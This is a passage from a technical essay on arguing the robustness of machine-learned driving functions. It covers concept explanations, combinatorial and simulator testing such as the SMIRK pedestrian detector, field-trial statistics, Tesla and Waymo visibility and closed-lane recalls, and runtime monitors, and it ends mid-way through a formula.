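The tests by Kenny and colleagues on a real self-driving car are good evidence for this reply. The car stopped safely every time it approached a cyclist, so each run would have counted as a success if judged only by its outcome. But the "close to cyclist" score stayed below 1%, and the safety driver noticed this and began to start the tests at lower speeds. The team later found that the planning network had no suitable input for cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist. Separate rule-based systems had stopped the car.

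In another test, the car kept braking beside a traffic cone. The driver blamed the cone, but the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" had risen just before the car stopped. This explanation suggested that the car was braking for what it took to be a stopped vehicle. The team removed the cone, and the car still braked at the same place, which supported the hypothesis.

Kenny and colleagues then described the events to 120 people online. Those who saw the concept explanations agreed less with the driver's mistaken first beliefs (an average rating of 3.37) than those who saw a generic explanation (5.46). The concept explanations were clearly persuasive, and in these cases they led people away from mistaken beliefs. The study did not include false explanations, so it doesn't show whether those would have been just as persuasive.

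Other inspections have also turned up faults or suggested where to test:

- In *Tell me why* (2025), one of the 77 prototypes in an image classifier responded to text such as signatures, which may be an accidental cue.
- *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) found that a model's internal representation of an object deteriorates with distance, even for something as simple as whether the object is there. This is a reason to test at long range.
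- *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) derived readable rules about the outside conditions in which a perception system becomes unreliable. They describe when the system fails rather than what it has learned, but that is useful for planning tests.

Few studies measure how many faults an inspection misses. Bolaños and colleagues did, because they had planted the cues themselves. They extracted the most influential moments of each clip, had six AI models describe them, and kept descriptions that at least three models shared. This clearly exposed three of the four cues that the networks had learned. The fourth was wind in the bird clips, for which the method produced only "continuous sound", although the network's score fell from 0.889 to 0.713 without the wind. Someone who listened to the clips might have recognised the wind. A microphone in a wheel housing also records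 steady background noise, so the missed cue is the most relevant of the four for tyre noise.

People cannot recognise some of the cues that models use. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) points out that networks can determine a patient's sex from a brain scan, although clinicians generally cannot identify the features they use. Grouping many heat maps and having people examine the groups only partly solves the problem. According to *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026), this approach can hide cues that change position or appear in only some of the images.

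A fault found by inspection is therefore stronger evidence than a clean result. Suppose that 20% of models rely on an accidental cue, and that inspection detects 75% of these and never rejects a sound model. After a clean inspection, the probability that the model relies on such a cue falls from 20% to 0.05 / 0.85, or about 6%. If inspection detects only 30% of them, the probability is still about 15%.

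For the tyre-noise classifier, premise 3 has better support than it would for a deep network, because the experts examined the quantities that the function actually uses. It is still uncertain how well they could distinguish a good prototype from a bad one. Engineers could measure this by training a second classifier with a planted cue, such as wet roads recorded in only one car, and asking experts to pick the good prototype from each of ten unlabelled pairs. Someone who guessed would get nine or more right only about 1% of the time. Even an expert who passed could judge only what the classifier had learned, not how an untested combination of tyre and road sounds.

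## Controlled tests and simulation across the operating conditions

The fourth premise of the robustness argument is that untested combinations of factors behave like tested ones. To support it, engineers have to test some combinations and give reasons for leaving out the rest.

### Leaving tests out

In the tyre-noise project, Burton and colleagues tested only the smallest and largest tyres and left out combinations of factors that did not seem to interact. This assumes that performance at sizes in between is no worse than at the worse extreme, and that the factors do not in fact interact, meaning that the effect of one does not depend on the value of another.

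To check the sizes in between, engineers can test a few of them and record both whether the function passed and the margin, which is how far a wet-road sample lies beyond the "dry" threshold. If the margin were 0.9 for the smallest tyre and 0.7 for the largest, a margin of about 0.8 halfway between them would support the assumption. A margin of 0.3 would still be a pass, but it would reveal a dip that might be deeper at a neighbouring size. Knowledge of acoustics can help engineers choose which sizes to test.

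Checking for an interaction between two factors takes at least four tests. A new tyre at normal pressure might have a margin of 1.0, a worn tyre 0.7 and an underinflated tyre 0.6. Wear reduces the margin by 0.3 and low pressure reduces it by 0.4, so without an interaction a tyre that is both worn and underinflated should have a margin of 0.3. If engineers measure −0.1 instead, the factors interact, and the function outputs "dry" on a wet road.

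Factors that do not interact can still be dangerous together. If a function has a margin of 1, and wear reduces it by 0.6 and low pressure by 0.7, the function passes with either one but fails with both, because the combined margin is −0.3. Experts who find no interaction still have to calculate the combined margin from the separate ones. Burton and colleagues do not say which combinations they tried before ruling out interactions.

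### Sixteen tests or 1,728

The stop-sign table has six features with three or four levels each. Its 1,728 combinations are few enough to compare different ways of choosing tests. A team that varies one feature at a time needs 16 tests, one baseline in good conditions and one for each of the 15 other levels.

In combinatorial testing, a method from software engineering, testers choose tests so that every combination of levels of any two features (or any three, and so on) appears at least once. This set of tests is called a covering array. For the stop-sign table, an array that covers all pairs needs at least 16 tests, because rain and fog have four levels each and so form 16 pairs.

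| Method | Combinations to test | Is a failure that needs three particular levels certain to appear? |
|---|---|---|
| One feature at a time | 16 | No |
| Every pair of levels | At least 16 | No |
| Every triple of levels | At least 64 | Yes |
| Every combination | 1,728 | Yes |

The six features have 183 pairs of levels between them. Varying one feature at a time covers only 90 of these, and each of those 90 contains at least one harmless baseline level. A covering array includes all 183 with little or no extra effort, so varying one feature at a time is seldom the better choice, except that it makes the cause of a failure easier to identify.

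Suppose the detector fails only when heavy rain, low-angle glare and severe damage to the sign occur together, as they do in 36 of the 1,728 combinations. Varying one feature at a time will never reveal the failure. A pairwise array of 16 tests may miss it too, since it can include at most a third of the 48 combinations of rain, glare angle and damage. The array will contain heavy rain with low-angle glare, but perhaps only once, and the sign may be undamaged in that test.

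What an array guarantees also depends on how engineers divide the conditions into factors. *M$^3$-Test* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions about images, makes this point about the type and severity of an image change. Treating them as separate factors allows a smaller array, but that array covers only lower-order interactions. In the stop-sign table, engineers could combine rain and fog into one "weather" factor with 16 levels. Covering every pair of weather and glare angle would then take at least 64 tests. Engineers could truthfully claim to have covered all pairs whether they combined rain and fog or kept them separate, so a reviewer has to ask what counted as a factor.

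Paterson and colleagues require the data to include samples of every viable combination in the table, a stricter rule than they set for the tests. In their worked example, the data contain too few images of heavy rain, so the engineers add synthetic ones. Engineers can deliberately unbalance the data for final verification by adding images at the extremes of each range and images of combinations that experts know to be difficult for drivers or earlier systems, such as an obscured sign in fog and low light. This may catch a three-factor failure that a pairwise array would miss, if an expert thinks of that combination.

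### Interactions in software and in learned functions

Pairwise testing became popular because of a finding about ordinary software. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) reports that studies have shown that interactions among a limited number of components cause nearly all failures. The structure of a conventional program makes this plausible. For example, a faulty instruction might run only when the speed is above 100 km/h and one sensor is switched off. Any test that combines those two conditions will reach the fault, whatever the other settings are.

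A learned function usually has no such instruction. Instead, each adverse condition can make its task a little harder until it fails. In an invented example, the required score is 0.75, and each adverse condition multiplies the score by 0.9. The score is 0.90 with one condition, 0.81 with two and about 0.73 with three, so the function passes every test with one or two adverse conditions and fails every test with three, whichever conditions are combined. A covering array would probably expose this failure, because many of its tests combine several adverse levels. A team that never added more than two adverse conditions to an otherwise perfect scene would miss it.

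*TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) examines how well tests with one or two changes to an input can predict the effect of three or four. If the changes act independently, multiplying the scores for each change predicts the score for all of them together. A model that stays correct on 90% of images after a contrast change, 80% after a scale change and 70% after blurring should be correct on 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%, after all three. Engineers can compare such products with measured results for pairs of changes using a chi-squared test, which divides each squared difference by the variation expected from chance and adds up the results. If the sum is too large, the changes are not independent.

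When changes depend on each other, Arif and colleagues train a second model on the results for single changes and pairs. This model is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Three kinds of change at six severity levels, including zero, give 216 combinations. One has no change, 15 have one, 75 have two and 125 have three. The random forest learns from the first 91 and predicts the results for the 125 with three changes.

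They tried this on four image tasks and one language task, and ran every combination to learn the true scores. The two tasks most relevant to driving were:

- traffic signs, with 12,630 images of 43 types of German sign and a network that was 97.6% accurate on unaltered images;
- objects in urban driving scenes, with 1,000 images and a detector that scored 82.2%.

The tests on traffic signs combined darkening, video transmission errors, blur and overexposure. The tests on driving scenes changed the position, scale, contrast and brightness of the image. Scores fell and became more variable as the number of simultaneous changes rose from one to four. More than 90% of the predictions for three kinds of change were within 0.1 of the true score, though this figure includes the combinations the random forest was trained on. Training on single changes and pairs gave better predictions than training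 on the same number of combinations chosen at random.

The finding about ordinary software therefore holds in a weaker form for learned functions. Engineers can often use results for pairs to predict roughly how much performance will fall when more conditions combine, but those results do not guarantee that they have found the failures. Among the 27 combinations in which all three changes were at level 3 or above, the predicted average was wrong by up to 0.109. With a required score of 0.90, an error of that size could make an unacceptable detector look acceptable. The direction of the errors is unclear because Arif and colleagues define an error as the predicted score minus the true one but call a positive error pessimistic.

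Testing factors in pairs also cannot reveal a failure that occurs only when three factors combine. In the stop-sign example, rain with glare, rain with damage and glare with damage would all give good results, so the random forest would predict a good result for all three together. Arif and colleagues say that changes that are independent in pairs are likely to be independent in triples "under realistic scenarios". This assumption is reasonable for blur and contrast, but a safety case would still have to defend it for each new set of factors.

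The image changes are also simpler than real weather. The tests included no rain or fog, and a darkened picture of a sign lacks the headlights, reflections and sensor noise of a real night. The results support the idea that engineers can predict the combined effect of simple image changes. It remains to be tested whether they can do the same for spray, low sun and a dirty lens.

### Coverage as evidence

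Engineers can calculate coverage for a set of training or test data as well as for a plan of tests. For combinations of *t* factor levels, the formula is:

$$\text{coverage}_t = \frac{\text{number of } t\text{-way combinations in the data}}{\text{number of valid } t\text{-way combinations}}$$

If a set of stop-sign images contained 150 of the 183 pairs, its pairwise coverage would be about 82%. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) uses a variant that compares two data sets by the combinations that appear in one but not the other. Engineers could use it to list the combinations that occur on the road but are missing from the test data. The article also cites earlier work by Lanus and colleagues, who found that a data set with greater coverage produced a better model.

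Higher coverage does not by itself make a test set good at finding failures. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) links coverage to classification error but acknowledges that critics have challenged the use of combinatorial coverage in deep learning. *M$^3$-Test* cites an evaluation of a related measure, neuron coverage, which counts the neurons that tests activate in a network. In that evaluation, raising neuron coverage did not always reveal more defects. *M$^3$-Test* therefore judges a reduced test set by the share of the full set's failures that it exposes.

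Engineers could check a pruned test plan in the same way, by testing every combination once in a small part of the domain model and counting the failures that the pruned plan would have missed. If the plan would have missed none, that is evidence for premise 4 in that part of the domain and some reason to trust the same pruning elsewhere.

In *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024) raise a different objection to covering arrays. They tested an object detector on photographs chosen to cover all combinations of two, three or four features, and the measured quality did not match what the developers had stated. The more features they combined, the less the chosen images resembled the training data. They also tested a network that recognises attributes of pedestrians. Its developers' accuracy figure was about 95.5%, but a selection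 that gave all combinations equal weight produced a significantly different figure. The result was closer to the developers' figure when the test images had realistic proportions of each attribute, and closer still when they reflected how the attributes occur together.

Wiesbrock and Großmann conclude that combinatorial tests are insufficient on their own. This is right if the aim is to estimate average accuracy, but a covering array is useful for a qualitative argument because it gives rare combinations as much weight as common ones.

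A more serious problem for the qualitative argument is how many times to test each combination. "Heavy rain, low glare, damaged sign" describes a group of scenes that may differ in many ways. Wiesbrock and Großmann adapt the uniformity hypothesis from conventional testing. For a brake system, the hypothesis might be that any speed from 30 to 80 km/h gives the same test result. For a learned function, they require only that every scene in a group have the same probability of failure. If engineers find that some scenes in a group fail more often than others, they should divide the group further. This partly answers how detailed a domain model should be, a question the tyre-noise project left open.

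One successful test per group shows little. If a detector fails on 10% of the scenes in a group, a single random test will miss the problem nine times out of ten. Engineers need 29 random tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure probability is below 10%. A precise estimate takes far more tests. In an example by Wiesbrock and Großmann, confirming a failure probability of 5% to within half a percentage point takes at least 9,326 tests, of which at most 513 may fail. Repeating this for each of the 1,728 stop-sign combinations would take about 16 million tests.

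They also hold that engineers cannot treat one failed test as a bug to fix, because a statistical system will always fail on some inputs. This is true of an isolated failure, but engineers should check that it is isolated by repeating the test with other scenes from the same group. If most of these fail as well, the team has found a triggering condition, even if the system's average performance is good.

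### What people can still recognise

Engineers who test with altered images must decide how large a change the detector should tolerate. Each test is valid only if the alteration does not change the correct answer. That is a reasonable assumption for a slightly blurred stop sign but not for a grey image in which nothing is visible. Arif and colleagues suggest training a model to estimate the quality of altered images, so that engineers can leave out combinations of alterations that ruin the picture. However, relying on this estimate might also lead engineers to leave out difficult conditions that occur in real use.

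Human recognition can also set a limit. In the stop-sign example, Paterson and colleagues want to show that the detector is no less capable in fog than a highly competent human driver. They also suggest comparing the tolerable number of missed signs per thousand miles with the number a careful and competent driver would miss. They do not describe an experiment to measure human performance, but engineers could show drivers the same images at increasing levels of fog and record when the drivers begin to miss signs.

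Requiring the stop-sign detector to match human drivers can be stricter than requiring it to handle expected weather. If the detector copes with simulated fog up to a level of 0.5 and ordinary fog never exceeds 0.4, it passes the weather-based test. But if drivers can still recognise signs at 0.6, it fails the human standard. The difference would matter if fog were thicker than the experts expected.

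The comparison with human performance depends on how people see the images. Someone who can study a photograph at leisure may recognise a sign that a driver would miss at 80 km/h, but a driver sees the sign from several distances and may know the junction. Combined changes need their own measurements, because people may cope with fog or darkness alone but not both together. Competent drivers slow down when they can't see, so an image that nobody can recognise is still a fair test of whether the whole car behaves cautiously, even though it may be an unfair test of the detector.

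People are a less suitable standard for tyre noise. Few drivers can reliably judge from sound alone whether there is water under the wheels, so a classifier might match them and still be unsafe. Engineers can measure the water on the road instead.

### SMIRK: a pedestrian detector in a simulator

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents the safety case for a neural-network function in far more detail than is available for the tyre-noise project. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in ESI Pro-SiVIC, a commercial driving simulator. The team followed AMLAS, the University of York method, and released the code, images and full argument.

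In SMIRK, a radar first detects an object ahead. If the car would reach it in less than four seconds, YOLOv5, a neural network with about 7.5 million adjustable weights, searches the camera image for a pedestrian. A separate network, the anomaly detector, then checks whether the object resembles the training data. It compresses and reconstructs the relevant part of the image, and rejects the object if the reconstruction is poor. Finally, rules exclude physically impossible cases, such as a flying pedestrian. The car brakes only if the object passes all these checks.

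Borg and colleagues started with a small domain model instead of pruning a large one as the tyre-noise team did. Their operational design domain is a single-lane country road in clear daylight with the sun overhead. The car drives at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The domain excludes rain, fog, darkness and dirt on the sensors. Borg and colleagues varied the pedestrian's appearance, speed, direction and distance in 4,928 simulated scenarios, and ran another 100 with simple shapes such as cones and cubes, for which the car should not brake.

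The simulator offered only eight suitable human figures. Borg and colleagues trained the network on three of them and kept a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker for the final verification. Engineers from a different company led that verification. The table gives the main results on 208,884 verification images.

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
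| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |

The network alone produced too many false detections. The anomaly detector removed most of them, including every one triggered by a simple shape, but it also rejected real pedestrians, so the share missed at close range rose about eighteenfold. With the detector, false detections and missed pedestrians were both within their limits, and Borg and colleagues conclude that the component satisfied all its requirements.

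They also reported results for slices of the data such as running pedestrians, women and children. The results were weakest for pedestrians partly outside the picture. The network found 84% of them, and 78% remained after the anomaly detector. Children were hard to detect beyond 80 metres, where they occupy only a few pixels, but the component found 99.4% of them within that distance.

The slices also show a weakness that Borg and colleagues do not discuss. The anomaly detector caused 2,762 additional misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them involved the construction worker. If he appeared at that range about as often as the businesswoman, the published counts imply that the component missed him in 8% to 9% of the images, which exceeds the 7% limit that it meets for all pedestrians together. The robustness requirements include identifying pedestrians regardless of their appearance.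 The detector was trained on three people in casual or business dress, so it may have treated his work clothes as anomalous.

To test the whole system, Borg and colleagues divided each of six factors into ranges: the pedestrian's starting side, distance, appearance, speed and direction, and the car's speed. These gave 2,430 combinations, which a pairwise-testing program reduced to 25 scenarios. Borg and colleagues say these scenarios cover every pair of values, but 25 scenarios cannot do so for the factors as listed, because six appearances and five directions alone form 30 pairs. The published scenarios contain 21 of those pairs, and the nine missing ones all involve a pedestrian moving straight towards or away from the car.

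In the only scenario where a pedestrian moves straight towards the car, the pedestrian started running from 20 metres away while the car was travelling at 16 metres per second. SMIRK began to brake at the first opportunity, but the car hit the pedestrian at 15.99 metres per second. In a second collision, a pedestrian started 15 metres away and braking reduced the car's speed from 11 to 3.11 metres per second. Borg and colleagues do not explain why braking achieved so little in the first case, when the car had only slightly less time than in the second. Both runs counted as passes because the criterion required SMIRK only to start braking, not to avoid the collision.

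In the other 23 scenarios, the car avoided the pedestrian. In 13 further scenarios, it never braked for a simple shape. The team then repeated all 38 after randomly changing every numerical value by up to 10%, and these tests also passed. This is a modest check of the uniformity hypothesis, because it shows whether nearby values give the same result.

The team had already run more than 5,000 scenarios to produce its images, so running all 2,430 combinations would probably have been feasible. Pruning makes sense when each test requires a car, a track and the right weather. In a simulator, it can save a few hours but miss a direction in which the system performs badly. With ten factors of five values each, though, simulating every combination would take almost four months, even at one second per combination.

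### From the simulator to the road

SMIRK's results apply to the simulator, and Borg and colleagues say that nobody should use the system in a real vehicle. They did not systematically analyse how the safety case would change for real-world use, but they expect the requirements to carry over and the parts about data and deployment to change the most.

Their project offers several reasons for caution. Apart from moving clouds, the simulated scenes hardly varied, and they contained only what someone had put there. The network therefore saw very few things that were not pedestrians. It needed pictures of cylinders in its training data to learn to distinguish people from simple shapes. A real country road has scarecrows, postboxes and shadows, and the tests don't show how often the car would brake for them. The simulated radar also gave every pedestrian the same echo. Most people can judge whether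 a simulated image looks realistic, but Borg and colleagues point out that judging a radar echo takes a sensor expert.

A network trained and tested in the same simulator can also learn to rely on the simulator's flaws. If the simulator draws the edges of people slightly too sharply, the network can rely on those edges and do well on every test. Holding back some human figures for verification does not help, because the simulator draws them in the same way. The synthetic rain in the stop-sign example carries the same risk if the engineers use one program to make both the training and test images.

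Burton and colleagues reduced this gap by using both recorded and synthetic sound in their simulations. When engineers add noise to a real recording, only the noise is artificial, and they can compare it with noise measured in a car. But they can't use recordings to test a tyre or surface that nobody has recorded. Neither safety case includes a published comparison of the same scenarios in simulation and on a real road or test track.

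The most useful evidence that simulator results transfer to the real world would come from selecting scenarios at random, running each one in the simulator and on a test track, and comparing the results. Engineers would need to know the direction of each disagreement as well as the overall rate of agreement. If the two agree in 90 of 100 scenarios, the function could have failed in the simulator but passed on the track in the other ten, which would only waste effort. It could also have passed in the simulator and failed on the track, in which case engineers relying on the simulator would have missed ten failures.

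The number of track tests limits how strong the conclusion can be. If 30 randomly chosen scenarios that pass in the simulator also pass on the track, engineers can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in ten such scenarios would fail on the track. Lowering that limit to one in a hundred takes about 300 scenarios, again with no failures. Engineers can learn more from each run by comparing measurements as well as outcomes. For tyre noise, they could check whether simulated water shifts each frequency band about as much as real water does. If one band clearly differs, they know which part of the simulation to correct, even if the function's output was correct in both tests.

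## Field trials and records of deployed systems

The fifth premise of the robustness argument is that field tests would reveal a factor missing from the domain model. They might, because a public road, unlike a simulator, can present conditions that nobody listed.

### Planning and logging a field test

Burton and colleagues planned their test drives around selected properties from the domain model so they could check how many of the listed conditions the drives covered. They do not publish their routes or logs, but engineers could organise such a test for the tyre-noise function as follows.

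The testers choose routes, dates and tyres to produce particular conditions, such as worn tyres on wet concrete. During each drive, they record the microphone signals, the function's output and every factor in the domain model. To check whether a "dry" output is correct, they also need a separate record of whether the road was dry, for example from an optical sensor or an observer.

After the drive, the engineers check whether the recorded factors explain each error. If the function wrongly reports "dry" on worn tyres at low speed, and does so again when they repeat the drive, the domain model already contains the relevant factors and only the function needs work. If two drives match on every recorded factor but only one produces the error, they may differ in a factor that nobody recorded. The engineers then search for that factor, add it to the domain model and plan further tests with it.

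Learning from failures in the field works only if engineers can reconstruct what happened. In the University of York's *Are we nearly there yet?* (2020), Burton warns that these failures can be hard to reproduce, and that engineers may be unable to determine the system's state at the time. He suggests rebuilding unexpected scenes in a simulator and varying them to find the system's limits. He expects road tests to be best at finding problems that occur often or that emerge only when all the components work together, and simulation to be better for rare cases. This is a problem for premise 5, because the factors that experts overlook are likely to be rare, and a simulator does not contain factors that its builders overlooked.

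### The chance of missing a rare condition

If a condition occurs in a share *p* of all drives, the probability that *n* independent drives all miss it is

$$(1 - p)^n$$

If a condition occurs in one drive in 1,000, a programme of 1,000 drives has about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of never encountering it. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 2,995 drives.

A field trial reveals a condition's effect only if the system meets the condition and someone notices the effect. If the condition causes a visible error in only one encounter out of ten, the share of revealing drives falls to one in 10,000, and a trial of 1,000 drives has about a 90% chance of showing no such error. Recording the margin as well as the output helps, as it does in controlled tests.

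Test drives are seldom independent. A thousand drives in July give no information about wet leaves in November, and ten cars in the same storm sample only one storm. Engineers can improve their chances of finding conditions that the domain model doesn't list by spreading the drives over seasons, regions and drivers. It also helps to include routes that they did not choose from the model, because a route chosen to produce listed conditions may avoid the places where unlisted ones occur.

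The factors found in tests give some indication of how many remain. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed an estimate based on the number of items seen exactly once. If 1,000 drives reveal six new factors that each appear in a single drive, about 6/1,000, or 0.6%, of further drives should contain an unseen factor. If every new factor has appeared in several drives, the estimate is close to zero. The estimate assumes that later drives resemble the earlier ones and that engineers recognise each factor when it appears, so it is most useful as a warning to continue testing.

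### Collision-free distance

A team could instead ignore individual conditions and count collisions. Suppose that a system has one collision per *m* kilometres on average. The probability of driving a distance *d* without any follows from the formula for rare conditions, applied to a great many very short drives:

$$P(\text{no collision in } d) = e^{-d/m}$$

To claim with 95% confidence that the mean distance between collisions is at least *m*, the team must drive far enough that a system with a mean of exactly *m* would get through without a collision at most 5% of the time:

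$$e^{-d/m} \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d \ge m \ln 20 \approx 3m$$

Burton uses a mean of 3.85 million km between collisions, based on German crash statistics, and arrives at a required distance of 11.6 million km without a collision, about three times the mean. If one collision occurs, the required distance rises to about 18.3 million km.

The calculation assumes that

- the risk per kilometre is constant and one collision does not make another more likely;
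- the test routes have the same mix of conditions as later use;
- the team records every collision;
- neither the system nor its surroundings change.

Because of the last assumption, the team has to start again whenever it changes the function or its environment, as Burton points out. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, also stresses that the calculation assumes that the system and its use do not change. He adds that the long distances are needed when accident-free driving is the only evidence of safety.

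A system that merely meets the target will almost always fail this test. To have a 90% chance of completing 11.6 million km without a collision, it needs a true mean of about 110 million km between collisions. Rarer events need longer tests. *Autonomous vehicles cannot be test-driven enough miles to demonstrate their safety* (2016), a summary of work by the US research organisation RAND, quotes the view that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety. That distance (16 million km) exceeds Burton's figure, but RAND was concerned with deaths and injuries. At roughly one death per 100 million miles, the typical US rate, a system would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to pass the same test.

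A successful distance test puts an upper bound on the total rate of collisions, but it does not establish premise 5, that the list of factors is complete. A missing factor that causes one collision every 20 million km on average has a 56% chance of causing none in a test of 11.6 million km.

Burton suggests counting near misses as well, which are far more common than collisions. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small measurements, can then estimate how often the system would fail. For a system that detects wet roads from tyre noise, engineers could record the smallest margin by which it recognised the road as wet in each wet-road drive, and extrapolate to a margin of zero. The estimate assumes that failures are more extreme versions of near misses, and Burton says other evidence has to support such assumptions. A wet surface that sounds dry from the first metre may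 cause failures with no near misses beforehand.

### Tesla's driver assistance in poor visibility

Systems on sale cover much greater distances than any test programme, and regulators collect reports of their failures. For example, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) in October 2024 after four crashes in reduced visibility. FSD is a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras and requires the driver to supervise it. By March 2026, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) listed nine crashes, one of them fatal.

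FSD includes a degradation detection system, which is meant to detect when the cameras cannot see well enough and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA also learned of more crashes from Tesla's answers, and in each of these FSD either lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

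Tesla began developing an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it.

NHTSA then upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, and its opening document listed six further incidents that might be related (NHTSA, 2026). In July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) described glare, fog and airborne dust as "relatively common during vehicle operation" and asked Tesla which conditions the degradation detection system cannot recognise, and how many examples of fog, glare and dust its training, validation and test data contain. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the 24 questions. After another Tesla crash in October, Digital Trends' *Five years,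 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the visibility investigation as current, covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA has raised concerns in these documents but has not made a final finding of a defect.

Tesla built a system to detect reduced visibility, so it must have had that condition on its list in some form, but on the evidence so far it handled the condition badly. The record does not show whether Tesla's engineers had listed airborne dust separately, or which levels of glare they had considered. Their answers to NHTSA's questions about the data would help settle this.

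The case also weakens the assumption that operating records will reveal a problem. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying and analysing such crashes, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. Outsiders know even less, and Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, question how much the public can learn from redacted federal crash records.

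### Waymo on flooded roads and closed freeways

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo driverless taxi entered a flooded lane in San Antonio, Texas, on a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026), NHTSA wrote in its recall letter that the software could recognise the hazard and slow the car, but still let it drive into standing water on faster roads. Flooding was therefore a condition the software covered but handled badly, and the car would have passed a test that checked only whether it detected water.

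Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that the recall covered 3,791 vehicles and that Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and changed its maps on the day of the incident. These measures reduce how often the cars encounter deep water but don't improve how they handle it. In May, when NHTSA acknowledged the recall, Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy.

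Waymo's cars also drove into closed freeway lanes. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) counts at least 13 incidents, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that cars had also driven past ramp closure signs. Waymo stopped freeway trips and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June.

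After Waymo made corrections and returned to the freeways, the problem recurred. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101, and another tried to pass police vehicles holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in the state until the company shows that its correction works. Waymo then suspended freeway operations nationwide.

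Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. One concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo reported no related collisions or injuries, and the remedy was still in development. The other followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions and something then briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo had completed the update for this recall on 6 November. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the recalled fleet at 4,488 vehicles.

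The public record does not show whether Waymo's domain model included closed freeway lanes before the spring. It must have included them by November, because the company had already issued a recall and made corrections for them. The later incidents therefore came from a listed condition that the cars still handled badly. The case of the hidden officer is harder to classify. Waymo's engineers may have listed both hand signals and blocked views without considering a view that becomes blocked halfway through a signal. The model would then have lacked a combination of factors rather than a single factor, but the public record does not show whether this happened.

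The closed lanes illustrate how rarely a troublesome condition can occur. Waymo reported more than half a million trips a week at the time. The 13 incidents fell in April and May, when the fleet would have made about 4.4 million trips at that rate, so there was roughly one incident in 335,000 trips. A programme of 100,000 test trips with the same mix of roads would have had about a 74% chance of seeing none. (Many trips do not use a freeway, so tests that concentrated on freeways would have done better.)

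The factors in both companies' records, such as fog, floods and roadworks, are familiar ones, and neither set contains a clear example of a factor that experts could not have named. This is mildly reassuring about expert lists, but the sample is biased because investigators classify crashes by conditions they already recognise. If nobody thinks to record the real cause, investigators may attribute the crash to a familiar condition or leave it unexplained.

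### Monitoring conditions and inputs while driving

Engineers can build monitors that check the conditions during every drive instead of waiting for crash reports. One kind measures the surroundings and compares them with the limits of the operational design domain. The other, called out-of-distribution detection, estimates how much the function's input differs from the training data. Either can trigger the safe default.

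Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, designed a monitor of the first kind for a self-parking car. They traced hazards to measurable conditions and defined numerical levels for each condition. The most severe level of fog, for example, means visibility below 60 metres. During operation, the monitor feeds current measurements into a Bayesian network, a model of how probabilities depend on one another. The network estimates how likely the object detector is to work correctly and how uncertain that estimate is.

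They also refined the limits with decision trees, which learn simple rules from simulated drives. An expert should check the result, as the printed rules show. Two rules with the same limits on lighting, fog and sun angle conflict. One puts the car outside its domain above 43.79 km/h, and the other puts it inside above 56.64 km/h if rainfall is at most 1.84 centimetres an hour. A car travelling at 60 km/h in light rain within those limits satisfies both. If the fog values are visibility in metres, as in the rest of the paper, two further rules put a fast car in heavier rain outside the domain when visibility is better than about 2,600 metres but inside when it is worse. The simulated drives may have included too few examples of some combinations of conditions for the trees to learn sensible limits.

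A monitor that measures conditions can check only the factors on its list. An unlisted factor may still change the input, and out-of-distribution detection can then notice it. For tyre noise, the simplest detector would use the distance from known recordings in the feature space. Unlike the Euclidean distance that the classifier uses, the Mahalanobis distance takes into account how the features relate to one another:

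$$D(z) = \sqrt{(z - \mu)^{T}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (z - \mu)}$$

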